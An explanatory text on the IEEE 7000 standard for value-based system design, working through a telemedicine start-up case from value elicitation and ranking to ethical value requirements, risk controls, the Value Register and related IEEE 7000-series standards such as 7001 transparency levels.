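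The method uses three ethical theories because of experience with value sensitive design, an approach from the 1990s that Spiekermann and Winkler regard as its main predecessor. Value sensitive design does not commit its users to any ethical theory. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that many users therefore just listed benefits and harms, which amounts to utilitarianism by default. Such a list can miss slow changes in how people treat each other.

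TM's original business plan contained 12 values, including efficiency, convenience, flexibility, better health, security and privacy. The student participants identified 214 possible negative effects on values and 253 possible positive ones. After the researchers removed repetitions and gave the values consistent names, 93 distinct values remained. In 2022, Spiekermann and Winkler reported 54 unique value violations and 63 positive values for the same start-up. The totals depend heavily on how one counts, but all of them are far higher than the 12 in the business plan.

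The question about consequences produced the most ideas, and the question about character produced the most original ones. For example, participants worried that doctors who rated each other would become competitive and dishonest. They thought patients who could see a doctor at any time might lose the ability to wait, or lie to get a sick note. They also saw benefits that TM had overlooked. The company had treated privacy as data protection, but a patient who feared being HIV-positive might value being able to ask about it anonymously.

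### Core values, value qualities and value dispositions

Engineers need to know which of these values they can act on, and the standard has three terms for this. A core value is one the team identifies as central to the system in its context. A value quality, which IEEE calls a "value demonstrator", is a concrete way in which a core value is shown or harmed. A value disposition is a feature of the system that helps or hinders a value.

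For example, the value qualities of security include confidentiality, integrity and availability. Encryption is a value disposition because it helps keep data confidential. Engineers can install encryption but not security itself, since an employee might still give the password to a stranger.

The next table applies the terms to three of TM's core values. The participants and researchers suggested all the entries.

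| Core value | Qualities that support it | Qualities that undermine it | A possible disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Patients who cannot travel can see a doctor; anyone can learn who the good specialists are | People without computer skills or insurance miss out; patients on video get less care | TM's doctors cannot see a patient's insurance status |
| Privacy | Secure IT; anonymity | Patients lose control of their health data; others reuse the data | An anonymous chat for sensitive conditions |
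| Honesty | Openness about dealings on the platform | Patients lie to get sick notes; doctors recommend friends or take money for a recommendation | Patients can see who recommended each specialist |

Some dispositions are organisational. A database of excellent specialists does not promote equality if they refuse to treat uninsured patients. TM would have to recruit doctors willing to see these patients at an affordable price, which software could not do for the company.

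### Grouping and completing the values

The Value Lead sorts the participants' remarks into clusters, each with a core value at the centre and its value qualities around it. This requires interpretation. One participant asked whether patients would lie on video to get a quick sick note, and whether TM encouraged "a lack of accountability". The participant named accountability, but the Value Lead also has to recognise the concern about honesty. People can also use different words for the same concern. TM's participants mentioned security, anonymity and control over data, and the researchers placed all three under privacy.

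The sorting took the TM researchers several days and produced 14 clusters: trust, equality, efficiency, privacy, honesty, accuracy, knowledge, comfort, reliability, help, fairness, patience, safety and empathy. Health came up often but did not get a cluster, because the researchers thought all the others contributed to it.

They chose the core values mainly by counting how often each one came up. This method is easy to defend, but it favours the concerns of the largest group in the room. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a rarely mentioned value can be more essential than a popular one. They advise Value Leads to trust their own judgment, then ask the stakeholder representatives whether the clusters are right and whether anything is missing. Without that second check, one person's reading of several hundred remarks would determine what management gets to rank.

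Stakeholders seldom know everything a value involves, so the team completes each cluster by drawing on law and philosophy. TM's participants had named three qualities of privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation adds others, such as people's right to take their data elsewhere, the quality of the data, and a legitimate basis for any further use.

Accounts differ on when to do the full analysis. The standard and the TM case put it after the ranking, at the start of the work on requirements, while Spiekermann and Winkler's 2022 article puts it before the ranking. Doing it afterward saves work, since the team can skip values that management has ranked low. But an executive who sees only what stakeholders happened to mention may rank a value low because its cluster is incomplete, so a team with enough time would do better to complete the clusters first.

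### Ranking the values

According to IEEE's overview of the process, top management evaluates how important each value is to the system. Spiekermann and Winkler would have the team present the clusters to executives and stakeholder representatives together. The standard has seven criteria for the ranking, here in shortened form:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system benefits society and does no unnecessary harm.
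2. The organisation does not treat people merely as a means to its ends.
3. Leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own personal principles.
4. The organisation keeps to any ethical principles it has already published.
5. It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
6. It protects the environment as far as possible.
7. It considers existing ethical guidelines.

Criteria 3, 4 and 5 compare the ranking with what the organisation and its leaders already believe, so a company with low standards can meet them easily. Criterion 2 is more demanding but leaves room for argument. Spiekermann and Winkler apply it to a service that exists primarily to sell its customers' personal data, and they consider such a service unethical. TM's business plan mentioned patients' diagnosis data as a possible long-term source of income. Its main income would have come from fees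 and partner companies, so the chief executive could have argued that he was not using patients merely as a means.

After ranking the values, the team compares the ranking with the law and international guidelines, and moves values up where necessary. Spiekermann and Winkler also recommend a public statement of the priorities, signed by the organisation's leaders. They count readiness to abandon the product as a requirement of the method, since that is sometimes the right conclusion.

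TM's chief executive ranked the values with the researchers. They spread the 14 clusters on a table and moved them around until the clusters formed a plausible plan for the business. They came up with three plans, each with a different value at the centre.

| Value at the centre | What TM would become | Effect on the design | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A network in which doctors help each other with difficult diagnoses | Doctors share patient data, so security and data quality must be very high | The network fails if good specialists do not take part |
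| Comfort | The patient's first contact for any health problem | The service responds at any hour and may include home visits | Patients become dependent on constant care and expect quick prescriptions |
| Equality | A help desk that refers any patient to a good specialist | TM has little contact with patients and stores little data | Specialists are too busy or expensive, and those outside the database become envious |

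The researchers recommended the knowledge plan because it would earn the respect of the medical profession and improve care in rural areas. The chief executive chose equality instead, because he saw his company's purpose as giving everyone access to a good specialist. He ranked empathy, fairness and efficiency last, although efficiency had been one of the main attractions in his business plan. Spiekermann and colleagues then checked the ranking against data protection law and moved privacy above trust, and he accepted the change.

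The comparison of the three plans is the most persuasive part of the case. The same company could have built a research-grade archive of patient records or a small referral service with hardly any records, depending on which value it ranked first. A team that put off this choice until it was writing software would already have made much of it by accident.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

Reading a list of values first can mislead a team. Spiekermann and Winkler describe an exercise at their university on an indoor location tracker for a fashion shop with elderly customers. One group of students read a list of value principles that included privacy, and then named privacy as the most important issue. A second group, which had not read the list, visited the shop, talked to its customers and concluded that helpfulness was the most important value. Customers were willing to share their location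 so that a shop assistant could find them quickly.

The exercise is limited as evidence because the second group had no list and had also met the customers, so the visit alone might explain the result. That result would not free the shop from its privacy duties either. The legal check after the ranking could move privacy back above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the tracker to comply with the law.

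A better argument against starting with a list is that many values are never on one. Spiekermann (2021) observes in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that lists for digital technology usually include privacy, security, transparency and fairness. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's voice assistant Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to give a hug. Yandex's Russian assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. A designer choosing between these replies is choosing between compassion and toughness, neither of which is on the usual lists.

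Value Leads are therefore supposed to keep teams from starting with a list, and this must include the eight principles of IEEE's own EAD. The standard makes this harder because one of its annexes is a catalogue of typical ethical values, which IEEE suggests but does not require. Zimmermann and colleagues offer a technique that begins with the catalogue. This is quicker for a busy software team, but the team may then find only the values listed there. A sensible compromise is to use lists only after the stakeholders have answered the questions, to check for gaps.

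The process can also fail by starting too late. TM's chief executive heard the participants' concerns a year into his project. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, he did not want to hear that competition and distrust among doctors could undermine his idea. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and then dropped the ranking of doctors. Spiekermann and Winkler do not give the associations' reasons. But participants had warned, as a fairness concern, that insincere recommendations might exclude good doctors, and fairness was one of the three values he had placed last.

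The method had revealed the problem in time, but the person with the power to act on it was already committed to his plan. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that the method suits either the earliest phase of a project or a company in so much ethical trouble that it is ready to change direction. Their conclusion is narrower than IEEE's claim that the processes can also improve existing systems. An organisation can run the processes on a finished product, but it should expect to pay for major changes or ignore much of what it finds.

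Suppliers are a further obstacle. Spiekermann and Winkler cite an estimate that less than 30 per cent of today's software is custom-built. The rest comes in ready-made modules, which the supplier may not allow anyone to inspect. TM had a budget for five people and could not launch without third-party video software. It could use the analysis to identify problem suppliers, but it would have no power over them. A large customer could insist on audits, but a company of TM's size can only choose among the terms on offer, build the part itself or do without it.

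Generic technology poses a more basic difficulty because the team has no context to explore. IEEE admits that the standard is less usable for products such as a general camera system or a computer chip. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of Project Maven, a US military programme for which Google supplied computer vision. Google's engineers were unpleasantly surprised to learn that their general-purpose technology had a military use. The same kind of software can help recognise cancer or select drone targets, and no single group of stakeholders could represent both uses.

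Spiekermann and Winkler recommend thinking about possible uses as early as possible, and at the latest when someone trains or adapts the technology for a known industry. In a case like Maven, this would require an analysis before the military work began. But by then, the people who built the general technology may have no say in its use. The same problem affects large general-purpose AI models. IEEE's examples of suitable projects include a chat system for medical advice or language teaching, so a company that adapts a general model for one of these purposes can follow the standard fairly easily. The developer of the underlying model can follow it only by picking some typical uses and accepting that it will miss others.

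### Objections to the method

Utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics are all Western traditions, but IEEE offers its standard worldwide. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that most cultures have an ideal of good character. Confucian ethics has the *junzi*, a person of virtue, and Buddhism has *sīla*, or proper conduct. Every culture also has duties it holds dear. People from different traditions will therefore answer the same questions differently, and the fourth question should bring out whatever the other three have missed.

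This is a fair defence of the questions on character and duty, but it does not mention utilitarianism. The question on duty also asks for personal principles, which may suit a culture that stresses individual conscience better than one that stresses obligations to family or community. The fourth question is the best remedy, but the TM researchers did not use it, so their case is no evidence that it works. Spiekermann's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022) lists working group members from Europe, the Middle East, the United States, Australia and Latin America. That range is wide, but it omits the home regions of the Confucian and Buddhist traditions the defence appeals to. For an organisation using the standard, whom it questions probably matters more than which theory it applies, and it can correct its choice of people itself.

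A second objection concerns the German philosopher Max Scheler, whose 1921 work supplied much of the method's vocabulary. Scheler held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion, that people perceive them through feeling, and that they form a natural order. He ranked values higher if they last longer, satisfy more deeply and are worth having for their own sake. On this view, a chief executive who thinks privacy is outdated is wrong. Spiekermann and Winkler use the same theory to rank doctors' respect for each other above efficiency.

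Many people would reject this. In value sensitive design, values have no fixed order, and designers try to balance them when they conflict. Even for TM, the example is debatable. A patient with a failing kidney needs a specialist quickly, so efficiency protects the patient's health, which is surely as important as respect between doctors. If two careful teams perceive different orders, Scheler's theory implies that at least one is wrong but provides no test to show which. Spiekermann and Winkler concede that how people perceive values varies greatly with upbringing and experience. They advise engineers to trust their "value feelings" and to judge success partly from users' stories, which will not persuade anyone who doubts that such feelings are reliable.

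An organisation can follow IEEE 7000 without accepting Spiekermann and Winkler's philosophy. The standard defines a value as a conception that influences what people choose to do (quoted in Zimmermann and colleagues), which is compatible with almost any theory of value. The working group also replaced Scheler's term "value quality" with "value demonstrator", and none of the seven ranking criteria refers to a natural order of values. The objection counts against the philosophy much more than against the procedure IEEE adopted.

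The most serious objection is that a company ranks its own duties. The managers who decide how much weight to give privacy or fairness also have to meet sales targets, and the standard relies on their good faith. Spiekermann and Winkler answer with several safeguards. Individual executives must openly endorse the ranking. The stakeholder representatives should broadly support it, and managers should not impose it by "brute force". Laws and human rights agreements set the outer limits, and stakeholders give feedback on the priorities after launch.

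Law is the strongest of these safeguards. In the TM case, for example, data protection rules raised privacy's ranking. But the company would have had to obey those rules even without IEEE 7000, and Spiekermann and colleagues report no similar correction for fairness or empathy. Public endorsement can embarrass executives who later break a promise, but it has little effect if they promised very little. Stakeholder consent could restrain the company if the stakeholders were independent and could block a decision, but under the method, the company chooses the representatives and its leaders make the final decision.

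In the city with face-recognition cameras, the mayor's office would be ranking residents' freedom against its own wish to watch them. If it invited civil liberties groups and listened to them, the procedure would give it an early and detailed warning. But an office that wanted the cameras for political control could invite its supporters, publicly endorse the result and continue as planned.

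## Turning values into requirements and controls under IEEE 7000

After the ranking, a team has an ordered list of core values, each with its value qualities, but engineers need something more concrete to build. In the last three processes of IEEE 7000, the team writes requirements, decides how to protect each one, and keeps a record that other people can check. The three clauses on these processes fill only about nine pages of the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition. Spiekermann and Winkler explain the reasoning at greater length, and the TM case shows how the first steps went for one company.

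### Writing an ethical value requirement

Under clause 9, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements (EVRs) for each pair of a core value and a value quality. The standard, as quoted by Spiekermann and Winkler, defines an EVR as an "organizational or technical requirement" that serves the values identified by stakeholders and through the analysis of law and philosophy.

Informed consent, for example, is a value quality of privacy, but the phrase alone gives a designer little to work with. An EVR derived from it could be that patients can easily agree to the processing of their data after reading instantly accessible information that laypeople can understand. Engineers can then write system requirements that specify a particular screen, its wording and its buttons. Ordinary software planning begins at this level.

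One value quality often needs several EVRs. For TM, Spiekermann and Winkler divided informed consent into four:

- TM describes what it does with personal data meaningfully and in full.
- Patients give their consent truly voluntarily.
- Patients can easily decline.
- TM takes steps to keep people from agreeing to something they do not understand.

A screen can meet one of these and fail another. For example, it can give patients a clear description but make the "refuse" button so small that they can't easily decline.

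All four still depend on words such as "easily" and "meaningfully", which a company can interpret to suit itself. In their 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend setting a minimum threshold for each EVR, using consent as their example. European law already requires consent, yet many companies present long legal texts that few laypeople can follow, or cover half the screen with a form that stays until the user agrees. Spiekermann and Winkler want the company to agree the thresholds with its stakeholders so that nobody can quietly do the minimum later. In 2022 they treated numerical thresholds as something a team might add to its adjectives. The earlier advice is better because a tester cannot check whether a system meets a requirement defined only by an adjective.

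A testable version for TM might look like this. The wording and numbers are constructed:

- The consent screen has no more than 150 words, in a language the patient has chosen.
- In a test with 50 adults who have no legal or medical training, at least 45 can say which data TM collects, who receives them and how to refuse.
- Refusing takes no more taps than agreeing.

An outside tester could run this test and get a yes-or-no result. That result would still be uncertain. A score of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 80 per cent among all patients, so a company that needs more certainty has to test more people.

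The 150-word consent text also requires a decision that no engineer can make alone. If TM wanted to earn money from diagnosis data, a short, honest text would have to say so. Spiekermann and Winkler argue more generally that comprehensible consent depends on management first deciding how open the company will be with its customers.

### From equality to a hidden insurance status

Most of the requirements for equality, TM's first-ranked value, were organisational. Spiekermann and Winkler published an extract from TM's Value Register that lists five EVRs for equality, under qualities such as patient inclusion and access to specialists. None of the five is technical, so TM could have started on all of them without writing any software.

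One quality did lead to software. Participants had worried that patients would receive less care in a video appointment, and information that biased the doctor could make this worse. The path from the value to the design has five steps:

1. Core value: equality.
2. Value quality: loss of care.
3. EVR: uninsured patients receive the same care from TM's doctors as insured patients.
4. Threat: a doctor sees that a patient is uninsured and takes less trouble.
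5. Control: the doctor's screen does not display insurance status.

The value, the quality and the design choice come from Spiekermann and Winkler, but the wording of steps 3 and 4 was written for this example to connect them.

The control is easy to implement, and anyone can verify it by looking at the screen. But it conflicts with another part of equality, because an uninsured patient needs a referral to a specialist who will accept her. A doctor who doesn't know that she is uninsured may send her to someone she cannot afford. The software could solve this by removing unsuitable specialists from the list before the doctor sees it. A doctor who is about to prescribe an expensive drug also has a good reason to ask whether the patient can pay for it, and the answer would reveal that she is uninsured. So hiding the field reduces the chance of biased care but cannot rule it out, and it creates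 new work elsewhere in the system. A team is more likely to notice this if the EVRs for all the value qualities are in one register.

Spiekermann and colleagues also reduced the list before they wrote TM's requirements. They removed every value quality that TM could not influence by any organisational or technical measure, and they merged overlapping clusters, such as privacy and honesty. Both steps are sensible, but either can remove a value without anyone noticing, so the team should record its reason each time.

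### Three routes from a requirement

Once an EVR is in the register, the team decides how to fulfil it. Some EVRs need only a management decision. In the fashion shop with the location tracker, for instance, an app that lets elderly customers call for help is useless unless the shop employs enough staff to answer, and no software requirement can replace hiring them.

Where management action is not enough, most EVRs go through what Spiekermann and Winkler call the standard risk-based design process, which corresponds to clause 10. For each EVR, the team asks what could prevent the system from fulfilling it. Each answer is a threat, and the engineers add a control for each threat. For TM's consent screen, a team might find these:

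| Threat to informed consent (constructed) | Control |
|---|---|
| More than 10 per cent of patients speak too little German to follow the text | Translations, tested with native speakers |
| Marketing staff want more patients to agree, and make the "refuse" button smaller | Someone outside marketing approves every change to the screen |
| A patient in pain agrees to anything in order to reach the doctor | Before the call, TM asks only for the consent that treatment requires |

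Only the first control is mainly a job for the people building the screen. The second is a rule about who may change it, and the third changes the order in which TM deals with a patient.

For this route, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest some additions to the way software teams already work. Many teams write personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary users, and these should also cover indirect stakeholders. At TM, one persona should be a doctor who recommends specialists. That doctor might want to stay anonymous, while patients might trust a recommendation only if they know who made it. The team should then combine its controls with the ordinary functional requirements in one design and test them in the same prototype, because programmers work from one product plan and will probably put off ethical requirements kept in a separate document until the other work is finished.

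The deeper route is for cases where failure would do serious damage. Spiekermann and Winkler reserve it for especially critical values such as health or security, especially risky systems, and products that legally require an impact assessment. TM needed the deeper route for privacy because it handled health data, and European law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide income for breaches. Spiekermann and colleagues advised the same route for all the personal data TM would hold, including video calls and information about the doctors who made recommendations.

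On this route, the team first asks what would happen to each group of stakeholders if the system did not fulfil the EVR. The answer determines how much protection the EVR needs. The team then lists the threats, considers how likely each is, and chooses controls as rigorous as the possible damage warrants. It records any remaining risk in the register as residual risk.

It is less clear how much of this IEEE 7000 itself contains. Spiekermann and Winkler tie only the standard route to IEEE 7000, and write that the deeper one "has been standardized elsewhere", citing a German government guide to risk analysis for IT security. In the TM case, the company likewise had the option of using a recognised privacy impact assessment. An organisation with a high-risk product should therefore expect to use a second method alongside IEEE 7000.

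Spiekermann and Winkler's advice on likelihood also changed. In 2020, they argued that a team can calculate probabilities for some security and safety threats, but that many human and social threats are hard to quantify. For those, the team need only judge whether a threat is realistic, and then counter every realistic one. In their 2022 article, the team examines the probability of threats, with no exception for those that are hard to quantify. The exception is worth keeping because, although a company can estimate how often thieves steal passwords, any figure for the chance that doctors will become envious of each other would be a guess. Without probabilities, however, a team with little money can prioritize realistic threats only by the damage each would do.

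Cost is a bigger problem. Components built without a threat analysis are hard to fit into the deeper route, so Spiekermann and Winkler consider it necessary to build the system from scratch and perhaps move existing systems onto the new foundation. A company of TM's size could hardly have afforded this. Its best option is to reduce the need for protection, for example by storing less patient data, as in TM's equality plan.

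### A constructed example of the deeper route

Suppose a company like TM employs 40 doctors and stores the records of 20,000 patients. All figures in this example are invented. One EVR under privacy is that only the patient and the treating doctor can read a diagnosis. The team rates the possible damage as very high, because someone can lose their job over a leaked diagnosis and nobody can make it secret again.

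One threat is that a stranger logs in with a doctor's stolen password. The team estimates, from incidents at similar companies, that this has a 5 per cent chance per year of happening to any given doctor. With 40 doctors, the company should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 intrusions a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. Every doctor's account can open every record, so each intrusion exposes the records of all 20,000 patients.

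The team considers two controls. A login code sent to the doctor's phone would stop 95 per cent of these intrusions, reducing the yearly chance per doctor to 0.25 per cent. An access limit would let each doctor open only the records of patients with a recent or upcoming appointment, about 300 people.

| Controls in place | Chance of at least one intrusion a year | Patients exposed by each intrusion | Average number exposed a year |
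|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Phone code | 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Phone code and access limit | 10% | 300 | 30 |

The phone code makes an intrusion less likely but no less damaging. A team that added only the code could report a 95 per cent reduction in risk and still face a one-in-ten chance every year of exposing every patient it had. The access limit reduces the damage by limiting how many patients an intrusion exposes. The average of 30 is a little misleading, because it combines roughly nine years without an intrusion and one in which a stranger can read 300 people's records.

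The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. A convincing fake email to all 40 doctors could cause many thefts at once, so the team should list it as a separate threat.

The entry in the Value Register might then read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | 2. Privacy |
| Value quality | 2.1 Security of health data |
| EVR | 2.1.1 Only the patient and the treating doctor can read a diagnosis |
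| Threat | 2.1.1.1 A stranger logs in with a doctor's stolen password |
| Rating before controls | Damage very high (20,000 patients); 87% a year |
| Controls | Phone code at login; access limited to current patients |
| Rating after controls | Damage high (300 patients); 10% a year |
| Residual risk | A stranger reads up to 300 records about once in ten years |
| Accepted by | Head of engineering, with name, signature and date |
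| Reopen if | Any intrusion occurs, or thieves obtain more than four passwords in a year |

The numbers link each control to the value it protects. If a new manager wants to drop the phone code because doctors find it annoying, anyone can look up why it is there and what removing it would do. Spiekermann and Winkler extend these links to the product plan, so the company can also see how it ranked such features against others unrelated to ethics.

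The company has to judge whether a 10 per cent chance is acceptable, because the arithmetic does not determine this. Its patients, however, bear most of the risk.

### Suppliers and AI systems

Two annexes, each about two pages long, deal with control over parts of a system that a team cannot fully direct. Annex E covers systems made up of other systems, and annex F covers AI systems. Both are informative, which means they contain no requirements.

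The TM case includes a simple control sheet of the kind annex E covers. Each row lists a type of data, the kind of relationship TM had with whoever handled it, and an estimate of TM's control. Besides assessing the cloud and video suppliers, Spiekermann and colleagues rated TM's control over its specialist database and its network of doctors as high. The rating for the doctors proved optimistic when the doctors' associations later declined to cooperate. A contract or an organisation chart can show who is formally in charge, but independent professionals can still refuse to take part.

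A control sheet is most useful when the team reads it next to the register. Suppose one of TM's EVRs prohibits recording a video call without the patient's consent. If the video supplier offers only its standard terms, TM can write this requirement but cannot verify that the supplier meets it. TM should then enter the gap as a residual risk and name the supplier.

AI creates a different control problem because a model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. TM planned to train an AI diagnosis tool on the answers from its online form, which would include the lies that participants expected some patients to tell. A lie in one patient's file does limited harm, but a tool trained on thousands of such files could misjudge honest patients, and an engineer would not find the fault by reading the code.

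Hiding insurance status would be harder too. TM could remove the field from the training data, but a model might still infer the status from a patient's address or occupation. Retraining can also change how a model behaves, so a system that previously met its EVR thresholds might no longer meet them. A team that uses AI should repeat the relevant tests after each retraining.

IEEE 7000, the *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), gives little help with the technical side of turning values into requirements and controls. Its scope statement says it "does not give specific guidance on the design of algorithms" for values such as fairness and privacy. The working group decided in its first months that better AI and ethical algorithms should not be the standard's main subject.

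A team could use the standard to write a precise requirement, for example that the diagnosis tool's rate of missed serious illness may be at most one percentage point higher in women than in men. The team would need other guidance to select the training data, correct the model or decide whether this is the right comparison. Two other standards in the series, IEEE 7002 on data privacy and IEEE 7003 on algorithmic bias, are more relevant to those tasks.

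### Recording and disclosing decisions

The Value Register is the main product of the transparency process in clause 11, and Spiekermann and Winkler want it to show later readers what the project's goals were, who took part and who approved each decision. Their recommendations, put together, lead to this schedule:

| What the team records | Who should see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of the value priorities, signed by the organisation's leaders | The public | After the ranking |
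| The value clusters, and which stakeholders agreed or disagreed | Project managers and auditors | From the ranking onwards |
| The EVRs and their thresholds | Stakeholders, who agree to the thresholds, and auditors | Before design |
| The controls and accepted risks, with the names of the engineers responsible | Project managers and auditors | At each design decision |
| How well the controls work, and any values the team missed | Project managers and auditors | After launch |

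Only the first item is for everyone. The statement that Spiekermann and colleagues drafted for TM's chief executive to sign promised a platform "maximally inclusive for any patient" and care for patients' privacy, but it included no thresholds or risks. In the constructed example, a patient who read such a statement would learn that the company valued her privacy, but not that it had accepted a one-in-ten chance each year of a stranger reading patients' records. The standard's abstract refers to transparent communication with "selected stakeholders", whom the company selects. A company could go further by publishing its EVRs, thresholds and residual risks, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

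Spiekermann and Winkler admit that keeping the record takes time and does not suit teams that work fast and cheaply. They defend it by citing Volkswagen, which needed months to find out who had decided to put misleading emissions software in its cars, and when. They also expect people to act more responsibly if they have to sign for a decision. This could help in a profession where, according to a report they cite, 40 per cent of engineers do not feel responsible for the privacy and security of their systems. A refusal to sign would also give the team good reason to reconsider a design choice.

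Signatures can also put the blame on the wrong person. An engineer who signs for a weak control may have wanted a stronger one that management would not pay for. The register should therefore name whoever had the power to approve the stronger control, often the person who controls the budget.

The proposed measure of success is weaker. Under it, a company's "ethical maturity" could depend on how many core value clusters its design addresses, so a company with a weak control for each of TM's 14 values would score higher than one that protected the three most important values well.

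### Monitoring after launch

A team can predict only some of a product's effects, so it keeps updating the register after launch. Spiekermann and Winkler give two reasons to start a new analysis: a value quality does not appear as planned, or an unexpected one does. For example, a control may not work, or a product may prove addictive. The team should watch indirect stakeholders as well as users, because people who never use the system do not send in complaints about it. It should also update its description of the context of use, since customers may use the product in ways nobody foresaw.

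If the team finds that it has missed a requirement, it writes a new EVR and looks for threats to it. If it has missed an important value, it goes back to the ranking, and management has to decide where the new value belongs.

The TM case covers only the early phases of the method, so it has no results from monitoring, but the equality requirement shows what monitoring could involve. Suppose TM's doctors spend an average of ten minutes with insured patients and seven with uninsured ones, although their screens do not display insurance status. The control is working as designed, but the EVR has still failed, perhaps because patients mention their insurance or doctors guess. TM would have to reopen the entry, find the actual threat and choose another control, such as a minimum length for appointments. To discover the difference, TM would need to have kept each patient's insurance status for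 analysis, which means more sensitive data to protect.

Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that whoever continues to service the system should do this work. If a supplier builds a product and a customer runs it, their contract should say who is responsible. Otherwise the supplier will hold the register without the customer's evidence that it is out of date.

### Reviewing a finished project

A reviewer needs the signed ranking, the Value Register and the product plan. The quickest check is to trace a few links in both directions. The reviewer can start with a highly ranked value and look for its EVRs, threats and controls, then for the features or management decisions that put them into practice. The reviewer can also take a feature that the company advertises as ethical and trace it back to the threat it is supposed to counter. Any missing link needs an explanation.

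Vagueness is the easiest fault to find in an EVR. An EVR needs a threshold if two competent testers could disagree about whether the system fulfils it. Even the extract from TM's register that Spiekermann and Winkler published is vague in this way, relying on adjectives such as "appropriate" and "systematic".

Some controls are chosen without identifying the threats they should counter. TM's original business plan, for instance, promised to protect health data through encryption. Encryption helps against outsiders, but the participants also feared that TM itself would reuse patients' data or pass them on, and encryption does not stop a company that holds the key from doing so. A reviewer who only checked that encryption was listed under privacy would miss this, so reviewers should ask which threat each control counters, and then whether any realistic threat has no control.

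Values can also disappear between the ranking and the product plan. The statement drafted for TM in 2019 included a promise to foster trust, honesty and accuracy. The example statement that Spiekermann and Winkler published for the same company a year later includes trustworthiness and accuracy but not honesty. They may simply have shortened the text. In a real project, a reviewer should ask why honesty was dropped, especially after the participants' warnings about dishonest recommendations. A value may be dropped for good reason, such as when it is merged with a similar one or there is no way to influence it, and the reason should be recorded in the register.

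The five published EVRs for equality at TM depend on management, so they would not appear in the software plan. A gap in that plan is therefore not always a fault. For these EVRs, the reviewer should look for contracts with specialists, a budget and a person in charge.

Dates and residual risks are also worth checking. If every entry dates from the week before launch, the team probably wrote the register to describe a finished product, too late for the analysis to influence the design. A register that lists no residual risk for a high-risk system is just as suspicious, because controls rarely remove a threat completely.

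## Measuring transparency, bias, safe failure and well-being

IEEE 7000 helps a team find its requirements, but a requirement such as "patients can find out why the diagnosis tool referred them" doesn't specify how good the explanation must be or how to test it. For that, the team can turn to other texts in the 7000 series, most of which cover a single property. Some help much more than others. IEEE 7001 has numbered levels of transparency that an assessor can check one by one, while a team using IEEE 7003 has to choose its own measure of bias.

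The year in each standard's number is the year IEEE's Standards Board approved the text, and publication sometimes came later. IEEE published 7001-2021 in March 2022, and IEEE (2025) gives January 2025 as the publication date of 7003-2024.

| Text | Subject | Status and date | What a team gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency | Active standard, published 4 March 2022 | Graded levels for five groups of people |
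| IEEE 7002-2022 | Data privacy | Standard, 2022 | An engineering process for systems that use personal data |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Active standard, published 24 January 2025 | A process and a running record of decisions about bias |
| IEEE 7005 | Employers' data on staff | Standard, published after August 2021 | Rules for handling employees' data |
| IEEE 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design | Active standard, published 5 July 2024 | Requirements for mechanisms that limit harm when a system fails |
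| IEEE 7010-2020 | Human well-being | Recommended practice, 2020 | An impact assessment with indicators |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | Emulated empathy | Active standard, published 28 June 2024 | Guidance for systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions |
| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI | Active recommended practice, published 12 June 2026 | Guidance for AI companions, co-pilots and similar products |
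| P7009.1 | Intervening when a running system behaves abnormally | Project, authorised 12 November 2024 | No published text yet |

An employer may need both 7002 and 7005. IEEE planned 7002 to cover the personal data of employees as well as customers, according to the project description in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). Before IEEE had published 7005, *AI at work* (2021) named it, along with 7002 and 7003, as particularly relevant to human resources.

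### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 applies to any system that can make decisions itself, a category in which IEEE includes chatbots, medical diagnosis software, vehicles and care robots. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that IEEE approved later that year. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relate to the causes of the system's behaviour and be in a form the recipient can understand. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. NIST uses "explainability" to mean showing how a system reached a decision, to any audience, so a company that works with both texts should specify which meaning it intends.

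Because people need different information, the draft has a separate scale for each of five groups:

- Users need to understand what the system is doing and predict what it will do next.
- The general public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designer checked the system. For a system that learns, the higher levels include details of where the training data came from.
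- Accident investigators need a record of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also want evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

The scales run from 0 to 5. Each level describes a feature, and the assessor only has to check whether the system has it. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system already had or could easily add. It made the higher levels harder, and some required techniques that were still being researched in 2021. The next table gives shortened versions of two of the scales as they apply to robots.

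| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
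| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if ...?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For investigators, a robot at level 4 also has the log required at level 3. The users' scale is not cumulative, because a designer may provide the interactive guide instead of the manual. An assessor therefore has to list every level the robot reaches on the users' scale.

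The difference between levels 2 and 4 for investigators can determine whether anyone learns from an accident. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of a group of driverless cars with simple event recorders. The data showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

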